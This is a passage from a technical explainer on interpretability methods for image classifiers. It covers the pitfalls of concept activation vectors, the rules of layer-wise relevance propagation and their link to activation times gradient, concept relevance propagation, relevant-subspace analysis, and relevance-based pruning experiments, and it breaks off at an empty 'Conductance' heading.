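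The paper recommends comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting their scores. If the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" are very similar, the user can't attribute the score to either concept alone. The "red" CAV often had a negative similarity to the "blue" and "green" CAVs, presumably because an object has only one colour. A unit that responds to blue can therefore have a large negative entry in the "red" CAV even if it doesn't respond to red at all.

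### Where the concept appears

If all the striped pictures have their stripes on the left, a CAV in a convolutional layer will represent "stripes on the left", and its entries for units on the right of the same channel will be close to zero. Someone who ranks single units by these entries would then conclude that only the left half of the channel matters, even though the difference between the halves came from the choice of pictures.

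*Explaining Explainability* squares the CAV's entries at each position, adds them up and takes the square root, which gives a map of where the CAV is large. The maps were even when the concept pictures had stripes all over and lopsided when the stripes were on one side.

CAVs that depend on position can also show whether a network's sensitivity to a concept depends on where the concept appears. The researchers trained a network on a class called "striped triangles on the left" and tested it with separate CAVs for each side. "Stripes on the left" and "triangle on the left" had high scores, while the scores for the same concepts on the right often didn't differ significantly from the random baseline.

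### A trial on skin cancer

The researchers applied these checks to a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma. The concepts included medical features, such as irregular streaks, and possible distractions, such as rulers and dark corners. The researchers used 70 pictures and trained 30 CAVs for each concept.

With random skin pictures as the comparison set, the CAVs for medical features had an accuracy of only 50–65%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then used pictures labeled as lacking the feature, and accuracy rose to 60–75%. But the CAVs for the opposite features "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" were now more similar than those of most other pairs. This is probably because both were trained against the same pictures without vascular structures, so each partly represented whatever distinguished those pictures from the rest.

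The researchers concluded that neither set of CAVs for medical features could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked reasonable. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Without the similarity check, a user would probably have accepted the scores.

The CAVs for the distractions were 80–90% accurate, but this didn't guarantee a clear answer either. "Ruler" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in a later one, although the two CAVs' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. When the researchers flipped the concept pictures at random, which removes any bias towards one side, some of these CAVs improved and more of the scores became significant.

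### Altered concept pictures

A CAV depends on a few dozen concept pictures, so changing them can change the explanation while the network stays exactly the same. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, made small changes to concept pictures and found that TCAV could then be wrong in both directions. A relevant concept, such as scales for snakes, appeared much less important, and an irrelevant one, such as corgis for honeycombs, appeared important. The effect varied with the class, concept and layer, and some pictures altered with one network in mind also misled TCAV on others. (The score in these experiments was the average sensitivity instead of the share of positive ones.)

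Deliberate tampering is a concern mainly when someone has a reason to mislead an auditor. Brown and Kvinge call the concept pictures a single point of failure, and this is also true when the flaws are accidental. A simple precaution is to collect a second set of concept pictures from another source and check whether the score stays about the same.

### Artefacts the network had never seen

Correlations in the test pictures can also give a high score to something that was absent from the network's training. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, inserted a dark microscope border into skin pictures. They trained ten versions of VGG-16 to recognise skin conditions, varying the share of melanoma pictures with the border from 0% to 90%. The more often the border appeared in training, the more the network relied on it. The network trained at 90% was 7.0 percentage points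 more accurate on pictures with the border than on those without it.

The network trained at 0% is the important case because it couldn't have learned to use the border as a sign of melanoma. Rane and colleagues tested it on nine collections of pictures, across which the correlation between the border and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. Both classifier-based and pattern-based CAVs still gave the border considerable importance in the last two layers. Most of the pictures with a border showed melanoma, so a direction that separates them from the rest also points towards melanoma, which the network is certainly sensitive to.

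They repeated the test with a timestamp that appeared in none of the training pictures. This time they used the network trained with the border in 40% of the melanoma pictures, and the timestamp appeared mostly in test pictures that also had the border. To compare methods, they converted each TCAV score to

importance = |TCAV score − 0.5| ÷ 0.5

and divided it by the total for all nine artefacts and nine diagnoses. If all 18 were equally important, each would get 5.6%. The timestamp got about 9% with pattern-based CAVs. With classifier-based CAVs, its share moved between 0.5% and 11% from one test collection to the next.

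This is good evidence that a TCAV score can reflect a correlation in the test pictures rather than something the network has learned. But Rane and colleagues didn't run significance tests in this experiment, and Kim and colleagues' test might have rejected some of the erratic scores. It would be less likely to reject a consistent score from a CAV that always points partly towards the border. The conversion also treats scores of 0 and 1 as equally important, and this close to the output even a very small sensitivity can produce either.

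The correct answer of zero is also based on the training data. A network that has never seen a timestamp may still respond to one, because its filters detect bright strokes of any kind. Pasting the timestamp into ordinary pictures and measuring the change in the melanoma logit would show whether the timestamp affects the logit even though the network never learned it as a shortcut.

Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, scores all the concepts and diagnoses together. It looks for the combination of them and the direction in the layer that vary together most strongly, subtracts both, and repeats the search on what is left. For each direction, it then adds the concepts and diagnoses one at a time, starting with the largest weight, and assigns each only the variance that the earlier ones didn't explain. If the border and melanoma explain some of the same variance and melanoma has the larger weight,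 ICON assigns the shared part to melanoma. It also reports the variance that none of them explains.

The early layers of the network trained without the border encoded it, since it was visible in the test pictures, but ICON gave it a share of less than 1% in the last two layers. The timestamp also stayed below 1%. Across the ten networks, the border's share in the logits rose from about 0% to 43%. Following a concept from layer to layer can therefore help separate information that the network discards from information that reaches its answer.

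Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated data, where they knew each concept's true share of the variance. In the last hidden layer, ICON had an error of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best of the seven other methods had 0.39. This comparison favours ICON over TCAV, because TCAV scores were never meant to be shares of variance. ICON can underestimate a concept that the network does use if a more strongly weighted concept overlaps with it. It also doesn't intervene in the network, so Rane and colleagues recommend checking its results with separate tests.

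They did this for a network that estimates people's age from brain scans. A linear probe scored employment status highest after age itself. Employment status is easy to predict from an age estimate because older people are more often retired. ICON gave it almost no importance. When Rane and colleagues held age and the other leading concepts constant, they found no significant link between employment status and the network's estimate. They did find small but significant links for the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age: the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol.

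## How does layer-wise relevance propagation score a unit?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't use concept pictures, so a poor choice of them can't distort its scores the way it can distort a CAV. But LRP has several rules for dividing a logit into the units' shares, or relevances, and the choice of rule can change whether a unit appears to support a class, oppose it or have nothing to do with it.

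### One step backwards

Before applying ReLU, each unit k computes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer:

zₖ = a₁ × w₁ₖ + a₂ × w₂ₖ + … + bias

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j, and wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit k. The product aⱼ × wⱼₖ is unit j's contribution to unit k. If unit k has relevance Rₖ, the basic rule (also called the 0 rule) passes back to unit j

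(aⱼ × wⱼₖ ÷ zₖ) × Rₖ

Unit j's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units in the next layer. At the output, the chosen class starts with a relevance equal to its logit, and every other class starts with zero.

Suppose two units have activations of 2 and 1 and feed one unit in the next layer with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias. Their contributions are 2 and −1, which add to 1. If the receiving unit has a relevance of 1, the basic rule gives the first unit a relevance of 2 and the second a relevance of −1. The negative relevance means that the second unit lowers the logit.

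The two relevances add up to the relevance of the receiving unit. This property is called conservation, and if it holds at every step, the relevances in each layer add up to the logit. Biases complicate this sum because LRP treats each one as an extra unit whose activation is always 1. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) points out that the relevance a bias receives stays there, because it has no inputs to pass it on to. Because conservation applies to each layer separately, adding the relevance of a conv4 unit to that of a conv5 unit can count the same part of the logit twice.

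The other common rules change the fraction in the formula:

- The ε rule adds a small constant to zₖ, with the same sign as zₖ. Some relevance disappears at each step, especially where the contributions are weak or cancel out.
- The γ rule multiplies all positive weights by 1 + γ, which favours evidence for the class over evidence against it.
- The positive-only rule ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance among the positive ones.

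Applied to the same two units, they give:

| Rule | Unit contributing 2 | Unit contributing −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| ε = 0.25 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| γ = 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The positive-only rule gives the suppressing unit the same score as a unit with no connection, so it can't find units that count against a class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of explanation methods to choices like this one that users leave unstated.

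The positive-only rule is a special case of the αβ rule, which divides α times the relevance among the units with positive contributions and −β times the relevance among those with negative contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two units get 2 and −1 again. They would get the same scores if their contributions were 20 and −19, whereas the basic rule would give them 20 and −19. The αβ rule therefore keeps the sign of each contribution but limits the size of the scores. Users normally choose α and β so that α − β = 1, which conserves relevance. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) notes that other values multiply the total by a constant at each layer, which doesn't change a ranking within one layer.

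The basic rule is rarely used alone because it gives noisy pictures of the relevant pixels. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, show this for a small digit classifier and for VGG16, and attribute the noise to small values of zₖ, which make the fraction very large. They say the usual practice is to apply the γ rule in the lower layers and the ε or γ rule in the higher ones. For ranking the units in AlexNet's conv5, only the rules used in the three fully connected layers above it matter, because relevance reaches conv5 before it reaches the lower layers.

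### Activation times gradient

In a ReLU network, the basic rule has a simple result. Each unit's relevance is its activation times the derivative of the class logit with respect to that unit:

Rⱼ = aⱼ × gⱼ

The proof works back from the output. The logit's derivative with respect to itself is 1, so the formula is true there. Suppose that it is also true for every unit k in some layer, so that Rₖ = aₖ × gₖ. ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged, so an active unit has aₖ = zₖ, and the basic rule passes back

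(aⱼ × wⱼₖ ÷ zₖ) × zₖ × gₖ = aⱼ × wⱼₖ × gₖ

An inactive unit has zero activation and zero relevance, so it passes no relevance back. Unit j receives a total relevance of aⱼ times the sum of wⱼₖ × gₖ over the active units k, and by the chain rule that sum is gⱼ.

Since zₖ cancels, a small zₖ does no harm by itself in such a network, because the relevance to be divided is small too. The noise that Nyiri and Gibaru saw probably comes from the gradient instead. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends calculating the relevance as a gradient because this removes the fraction and the need for ε.

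The result holds only if the basic rule applies at every layer between the unit and the logit, with ε at zero or close to it. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) adds that the sums must include the biases, and that max-pooling must send relevance only to the position with the largest activation. Propagation must also start from the logit rather than the probability.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that for activation functions other than ReLU, the ε rule uses the ratio of output to input, whereas the gradient uses the slope. For tanh, an S-shaped function, an input of 3 gives a slope of 0.01 but a ratio of 0.33. Layers that rescale activations need their own rule, which *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) provides. The original AlexNet has such layers only after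 its first two convolutional layers, so they don't affect relevance in conv5.

*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that relevance is still the activation times something like a gradient when ε is larger. With ε = 0.25, a later unit with a sum of 10 passes back 98% of what it would under the basic rule, and one with a sum of 0.1 passes back only 29%. A large ε therefore discounts later units that are barely active, which are also the most likely to switch off if something earlier changes.

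Since activation times gradient is the gradient's estimate of the effect of zeroing a unit, the basic rule gives a quick estimate of the effect of ablation on the logit, for every unit at once. The estimate is exact in fc7, but in earlier layers it can be far off. Suppose that a unit with activation a = 10 affects the dog logit only through

3 × ReLU(a − 8).

Suppose a unit's activation a is 10 and the logit is ReLU(3a − 24), which equals 6. The logit's derivative with respect to a is 3, so the unit's relevance is 3 × 10 = 30, and the bias receives −24. Setting the unit to zero lowers the logit by only 6, because the ReLU outputs zero when a is below 8.

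LRP's rule always compares a unit's activation with zero. For this reason, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, group LRP with activation times gradient and separate both from methods that let the user choose the comparison value. Relevance can therefore overrate a unit that is active on every image, as zeroing can. Subtracting the mean from the activation first, as *Sparse but Not Simpler* does, avoids this.

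A unit's relevance and its share of the TCAV sensitivity, vⱼ × gⱼ, differ only in what multiplies the gradient gⱼ. LRP uses the unit's activation on the photograph, and TCAV uses the unit's entry in the CAV, vⱼ. Relevance is therefore the better estimate of how ablating the unit changes the logit, but it doesn't show which concept the unit responds to.

### From one photograph to a class

LRP scores units for a single image, so ranking them for a class requires some way of combining the scores. The obvious one is to calculate each unit's relevance to the dog logit on many dog photographs and take the mean. Here are three units on four photographs:

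| Unit | Relevance on each photograph | Mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 3 |

Both averages rank A and B equally, although B may matter only for one breed or for dogs in snow. Unit C ranks last by the mean and first by the mean absolute value. Both rankings of C are correct, because removing it would change the logit a great deal on every photograph, but the changes would cancel out on average.

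Absolute values also discard the sign. Higgs and colleagues used them to display scores for a small network that forecasts a chaotic system, then compared the scores with references calculated from the system's equations. They found that the clearest difference between one family of explanation methods and another is the sign. To find units whose removal harms recognition, it makes sense to keep the sign and look at the spread of scores across photographs as well as the mean.

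A channel's score is the sum of its units' relevance at all positions. Under the basic rule, this sum estimates how much silencing the whole channel would change the logit. If a channel has a relevance of 5 at one position, −5 at another and 0 elsewhere, silencing it should change the logit very little, but adding absolute values would give it a score of 10.

Average activations and average gradients are not enough to produce the same ranking. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0 on half of the photographs, and an activation of 0 and a gradient of 1 on the other half. The averages are 5 and 0.5, and their product is 2.5, but the unit's relevance is zero on every photograph.

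A high mean relevance doesn't make a unit functionally selective either. If a unit adds 4 to both the dog logit and the wolf logit, removing it won't make the network mistake dogs for wolves. Calculating relevance for the difference between the two logits corrects for this by giving the unit a score of 0. One also has to repeat the calculation for other classes on their own photographs, because a unit that scores 4 for dogs on dog photographs and 4 for cats on cat photographs probably supports recognition in general.

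### Relevance through one channel

Relevance shows how much a channel matters to a prediction, but not what the channel responds to or where in the photograph the evidence is. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), a 2023 extension of LRP, addresses this by tracing the relevance of one channel at a time. The user runs LRP from the dog logit back to the chosen layer, sets the relevance of all channels except the one being studied to zero, and continues to the pixels. The resulting map shows the parts of the image that supported "dog" through that channel, such as the fur. If the propagation rules conserve relevance, the pixel relevances add up to the channel's relevance.

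The user can also stop at an earlier layer to see which channels there supplied the relevance, information that TCAV can't give. In VGG-16, for example, one channel seemed to stand for "animal on branch", and its relevance for the class "bee eater" came from earlier channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown textures and colourful feathers.

CRP interprets a channel using the images on which it has the highest relevance, instead of those that activate it most. In one version of VGG-16, a group of channels responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The images with the highest activation suggested that these channels detect white strokes, but the images with the highest relevance showed that the network mainly uses them for written characters. One of the channels was relevant to several classes whose photographs often carry such watermarks, including "whistle" and "mop". It was also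 relevant to pumas, for their whiskers, and to spiders' webs. The network can therefore use the same channel to detect a real feature of one class and a watermark that happens to appear in photographs of another.

Four other channels in the network all respond to buttons, and on the same photograph their activations look much alike. Their relevance differs:

| Channels | Preferred buttons | Relevance to "remote control" | Relevance to "laptop" |
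|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Laid out like a keyboard | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Both round and angular | About zero | About zero |

Channel 446 mattered for typewriter keyboards. Ranking units by activation would not have shown these differences, and neither would the positive-only rule, which can't give a unit a negative share of a positive logit.

LRP can also start from a hidden unit instead of a logit. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) did this for a ResNet50 unit that detects ears. Earlier in the network, one channel was highly active on the ears and another on the background, but only the first was relevant to the ear unit. Channels for grass may be active in most photographs of animals, so a method that uses only activation can easily include them in an animal detector by mistake.

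### Functions spread over several units

Everything so far treats a unit or a channel as the thing to score. If the network represents dogs by a combination of channels, each one may get a modest relevance and none will stand out. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, extend relevance to directions. Let a be the list of activations at one position, and let c be the list of each unit's relevance divided by its activation. Under the basic rule, c is the gradient. The relevance of a direction u, a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1, is

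R = (u · a) × (u · c)

For a direction u that contains only one unit, (u · a) × (u · c) is the unit's ordinary relevance. If two units both have an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1, each has a relevance of 1. The direction (0.71, 0.71), which raises both together, has a relevance of 2. The direction (0.71, −0.71), which raises one and lowers the other, has a relevance of 0. The total is 2 for both the units and the directions, but the first direction accounts for all of it. The link with ablation remains, because (u · a) × (u · c) is also the drop in the logit, estimated from the gradient, when the part of the activations along u is removed.

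Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the direction with the highest average relevance over images of a class. It resembles principal component analysis (PCA), but PCA, in the form used here, finds the direction along which the activations are largest, whether or not the later layers respond to it. The exact solution to PRCA is the leading eigenvector of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ over the images. The next eigenvectors give further directions.

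Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA on 50 ImageNet classes and seven classes of places. They kept only one direction in a layer, used LRP to trace its relevance back to the image, and covered the image patch by patch, starting with the most relevant. If the explanation is good, the class logit falls quickly and the area under its curve is small:

| Part of the layer kept | VGG16, ImageNet | ResNet18, places |
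|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5.97 | 3.60 |
| A random direction | 9.28 | 4.81 |
| The most relevant channel | 7.67 | 3.98 |
| The PCA direction | 7.92 | 3.89 |
| The PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.80 |

In VGG16, the best direction did much better than the best single channel, which suggests that the evidence for a class lies in a combination of channels. In ResNet18, the difference is smaller than the margin of error. PRCA also did better than the whole layer in VGG16. Chormai and colleagues think that keeping one direction removes inhibitory signals, which can hide mildly relevant parts of the image. However, covering patches tests the pixel map, not whether the network needs the direction.

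A class may depend on several things, so disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the layer into a fixed number of subspaces, which are sets of directions. It looks for a division in which every subspace has high relevance on some images and none accounts for most of the total. For basketball in VGG16, four subspaces corresponded to the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball. In a version of the patch test for several subspaces, DRSA scored 2.81, compared with 3.36 for channels grouped by their network dissection labels and 4.07 for random subspaces. DRSA has no exact solution, so the search starts from a random division and may not find the best one.

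### Rules that ignore the later layers

A score meant to find dog units has to depend on which class the user asks about, but under some rules it hardly does. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why. The positive-only rule passes back only positive fractions of the relevance, so each step back through the network mixes the relevances, and repeated mixing makes the scores for any two classes more alike.

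Suppose that every layer has two units, A and B. At each step, A passes 70% of its relevance to the A below and 30% to the B below, while B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. The relevance for "dog" starts entirely in A, and the relevance for "cat" entirely in B:

| Steps back | A's share for "dog" | A's share for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58% | 56% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

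After five steps, the scores are nearly the same for both classes. Each step multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries, and under fairly general conditions the product of many such matrices approaches rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns all starting relevances into the same pattern, and only the scale can differ.

Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Under the positive-only rule, the map for the correct class was almost identical to the map for a random class. In a picture with a Persian cat and a spaniel, the maps for the two animals were nearly indistinguishable. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 had the same problem. With α = 5 and β = 4, the problem was weaker in VGG-16, but the maps were noisy. The basic rule did not have this problem because it amounts to activation times gradient. TCAV does not have it either, because it uses the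 gradient directly.

The maps show relevance at the pixels, after it has passed back through the whole network. Relevance passes through fewer layers to reach a hidden unit, so the amount of class-specific information lost depends on the layer. In fc7, one step below the logits, the positive-only rule still gives each class its own ranking, although it hides the units that suppress the class. Class-specific rankings from this rule are less trustworthy in earlier layers.

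Many users combine rules, applying the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues found that this only partly helps. In VGG-16, the class could change how strongly whole regions of the map were highlighted, but not the details within them. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the maps still converged. The combination works well for conv5 in AlexNet because the relevance has passed through only fully connected layers and max-pooling. The result there is activation times gradient. The αβ rule would first affect the scores at conv4.

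Another proposed remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts the map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. Sixt and colleagues object that the two maps still converge, so subtracting them leaves only a tiny difference.

One reply concerns another test that Sixt and colleagues ran. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the maps changed. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) reports that *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that this procedure tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so large activations still make large contributions. The 2022 paper also shows that the test ranks explanation methods differently from tests that hide parts of the image. A map may therefore stay similar for reasons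 that have little to do with its quality. This is a fair objection to the randomisation test, but it doesn't affect the comparison between two classes, in which the network keeps its trained weights.

Zheng and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that rules which drop negative terms produce maps that resemble the input, and they prove it for a random network with one wide hidden layer. In their view, such a map shows the information in the image that the network uses, not a score for each pixel. That may justify using the maps as pictures, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rank units, because a ranking that mostly reproduces the input to the calculation would reveal little about what the later layers do with it.

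### Changes to LRP in 2025 and 2026

To reduce the noise of the basic rule, Nyiri and Gibaru propose relative LRP (R-LRP), which avoids the division by zₖ. It passes back aⱼ × wⱼₖ × Rₖ, divided by the number of units that feed unit k. In the first example, the two units would get 1 and −0.5, so the suppressing unit stays visible, and there is no ε or γ to choose. But Rₖ already contains the activation of unit k, which the division by zₖ would have cancelled. R-LRP therefore gives routes through strongly active units more weight than the gradient would, and its scores no longer estimate the effect of setting a unit to zero.

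Most LRP software needs a new rule for every new type of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which instead has rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. These rules covered nearly all the steps in 15 different architectures. On VGG, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 on a measure of how faithful the maps are, compared with 1.69 for a specialised implementation.

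When a network adds two numbers, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting the relevance between them in proportion to their absolute values. Such an addition can occur in a ResNet, where a shortcut rejoins the main route. If the two branches contribute 2 and −1, they get 0.67 and 0.33 of the relevance, whereas the basic rule would give them 2 and −1 times the relevance. The branch that lowers the sum then appears to support the class, so someone using this rule to look for suppressing units could mistake them for supporting ones.

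*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) assigns relevance to whole paths through the network and uses these to derive the relevance of a group of units spread across several layers. This could avoid the double counting that comes from adding relevances across layers.

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, show that LRP solves an optimisation problem. Of all the ways to send relevance back while conserving it at each unit, LRP is the one that matches the proportions in which activation flowed forward. By measuring the match connection by connection, they derive a new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which is computed by repeated rescaling. This gives LRP a firmer mathematical basis, but a division of the logit that is optimal in this sense can still be a poor guide to what the network loses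 when a unit is removed.

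## Does the classifier need the units that relevance ranks highest?

Removing the units with the highest relevance lowers the logit they were ranked for, usually by more than removing the most active units does. It is much less clear whether this also impairs recognition of other classes, because most experiments either measured only the prediction used to rank the units or removed the lowest-ranked units rather than the highest-ranked ones.

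### Removing the most relevant channels

In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a prediction depends on the channels that relevance ranks highest. They calculated each channel's relevance to one prediction, set the channels to zero one after another, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how far the logit fell. Their main example is a UNet, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, so they averaged the change over the object's pixels. They repeated the test with channels ranked by activation, by gradient, by Grad-CAM (which combines the two) and at random.

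Across 100 images, removing the most relevant channels lowered the logit significantly more than removing the most active ones. In a picture of a horse and its rider, for example, the most active channels may respond to the rider and barely affect the "horse" logit. Dreyer and colleagues also describe a sufficiency test, in which they silence the whole layer and then restore channels, starting with the most relevant.

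They measured only the object whose relevance they had calculated, so the test doesn't show that the most relevant channels are selective for it.

High relevance doesn't make a channel necessary either. Researchers used concept relevance propagation to trace part of the evidence for "safe" in one photograph to a watermark. They then silenced, one after another, the 20 channels with the most relevance in that part of the image. These channels had supported the right answer, but the network didn't need them because it had other evidence that the photograph showed a safe. The test covered only this photograph, so it didn't measure accuracy on safes in general.

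### Removing the least relevant channels

Many more experiments start from the other end, because engineers want to shrink networks by removing the parts that matter least. This is called pruning. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, were the first to use LRP for it. They calculated relevance with the positive-only rule, added it up over each channel's positions, and repeatedly removed the 5% of channels with the lowest totals. They compared this with three other scores:

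- the size of a channel's weights
- the gradient
- the Taylor score, which multiplies the activation by the gradient of the loss to estimate how much the loss would change without the channel.

In one set of experiments, the network was retrained after each round of pruning. A ResNet-50 that sorted photographs into 15 kinds of scene was 88.3% accurate before pruning. After 55% of its channels were removed, its accuracy was 85.4% when LRP was used to choose the channels and between 78.7% and 80.3% when other scores were used. But retraining lets the remaining units compensate for the removed ones, so these figures don't show which units the original network needed.

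The experiments without retraining are more useful here. Yeom and colleagues picked three ImageNet classes at random, deleted the other 997 outputs, and calculated all the data-dependent scores from just ten images per class. They repeated this 20 times. The table gives the largest lead in accuracy that LRP had over each rival at any stage of pruning the convolutional layers, in percentage points:

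| Rival score | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | 27.1 | 48.3 | 30.2 |
| Gradient | 28.0 | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| Taylor | 9.6 | 61.8 | 51.8 |

They also pruned four networks, including AlexNet, for the single task of telling cats from dogs. When they used LRP to choose which channels to remove, accuracy stayed close to 100% as they removed more channels. In two of the 20 runs, though, VGG-16's accuracy dropped sharply and then recovered, and they could not explain why.

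These leads may partly come from which layers were pruned. In VGG-16, pruning by LRP removed channels mostly from the layers near the output, while pruning by gradient or Taylor scores removed more from the early layers. Removing early channels tends to do more damage, so a ranking could perform better just by favoring later layers, even if it ordered the channels within each layer poorly. Removing the same number of channels from every layer would separate the two effects.

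### Better rules for pruning

Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, asked whether the positive-only rule was the right choice. They searched for the combination of LRP rules that kept accuracy highest as they pruned, again without retraining and again with three classes and ten images per class. They included a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, from which they removed either attention heads or units in the linear layers. The table shows what percentage of the channels, units or heads they could remove before accuracy fell below 95% of its original value, with a margin of error of three points:

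| Network and part | Tuned LRP | Positive-only LRP | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, channels | 26 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| ResNet-18, channels | 41 | 18 | 20 | 5 |
| ResNet-50, channels | 45 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| ViT-B-16, linear units | 57 | 48 | 33 | 26 |
| ViT-B-16, attention heads | 66 | 44 | 39 | 47 |

An appendix swaps the 57 and the 66. The tuned figures may make LRP look slightly better than it is, since Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues chose the rules by accuracy on ImageNet's validation images and mention no separate set for the final comparison. This bias can't explain much of the gap between LRP and random removal in the convolutional networks.

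For those networks, the simplest choice was nearly always the best: the ε rule in every layer, with ε set to one millionth. With such a small ε, the score is effectively activation times gradient, a quick estimate of how zeroing a unit changes the logit. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues think the rule works better for hidden units than for pixels because intermediate layers are less noisy and summing over a channel's positions averages out some of the noise.

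This seems to conflict with the earlier result, since the Taylor score is also an activation times a gradient and it did badly. The difference is probably that the Taylor score uses the gradient of the loss, which is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a high probability. At a probability of 0.99, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. At a probability of 0.5, it is −0.5. A ranking based on the loss therefore depends mainly on images where the correct class gets a low probability, and ten images per class may include hardly any of those. Yeom and colleagues avoided this problem in their LRP score by starting every image with a relevance of 1.

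Pruning worked best when it removed channels with relevance near zero first and kept those with strongly negative relevance, even though the latter lower the logit of the correct class. In VGG-16, this choice of pruning order affected the results more than the choice of rule in any part of the network. A channel that lowers the "dog" logit on dog photographs may also stop the network from classifying a cat as a dog, so a search for the units that a classifier needs should include both ends of the ranking.

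Attention heads are harder to rank. Removing them in the order given by positive-only LRP was no better than removing them at random. A set of rules designed to give faithful pixel maps for this transformer allowed only 51% of the heads to be removed, compared with 64% for the plain ε rule. A rule that explains the pixels well may therefore rank the units badly, at least in transformers.

How much of a network can be removed also depends on how much of the original task it still has to perform. When Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues kept all 1,000 classes, they could remove only a few percent of ResNet-18 or VGG-16 before overall accuracy fell noticeably, but about 20% of the transformer's heads or linear units.

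### What survives pruning

If a network can lose 45% of its channels and still recognise three classes, it didn't need those channels to tell the three apart. But pruning tests only the lowest-ranked channels, so it doesn't show that the highest-ranked ones are the ones that recognise the three classes.

Suppose a layer has 100 channels, of which every class needs 30, only dogs need another ten, and the other 60 do nothing. One score ranks the 30 general channels first and the ten dog channels next. Another ranks the dog channels first and the general channels next. An experimenter can remove the bottom 60 under either score without any loss, so pruning them doesn't distinguish the scores. Removing the top ten would, because it would damage every class under the first score and only dogs under the second.

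Pruning reveals little about the top of a ranking, as Yeom and colleagues' smallest networks show. These networks had 3,000 hidden units and learned to separate groups of points on a plane. Removing the 1,000 lowest-ranked units preserved the boundaries between the groups well, whether the ranking came from LRP or from the size of the weights. Yet the two rankings shared few of their top 250 units. The overlap was 8.3%, 8.6% and 23.2% on the three sets of points, while two random choices of 250 units would overlap by 8.3% on average. Both rankings could succeed because each left 2,000 units in place, and any two sets of that size must share at least 1,000 units.

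LRP rankings were at least consistent. When Yeom and colleagues calculated them from different samples of ten points per class, the top 250 units were about 93% the same, compared with about 48% for the Taylor score. This consistency is an advantage when few images are available, but a ranking can also be stable because the same units are active on every input, whatever the class.

Deleting the other outputs makes the task easier in another way. A network with only the outputs for cats and dogs doesn't have to distinguish dogs from wolves or foxes, so it may do well without channels that the full classifier needs for dogs. The three-class figures are also averages, so a loss of 5% could fall entirely on one of the three classes.

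In the pruning experiment closest to a single-class test, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues removed attention heads from the transformer while trying to preserve its recognition of two breeds of corgi. Tuned LRP kept the network's confidence high for longer than random removal did, but positive-only LRP did worse than random. The researchers didn't report how recognition of other dogs changed. To find heads that matter specifically for corgis, one would remove the highest-ranked heads from the intact network and compare the loss on corgis with the loss on the other 998 classes.

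### Conductance

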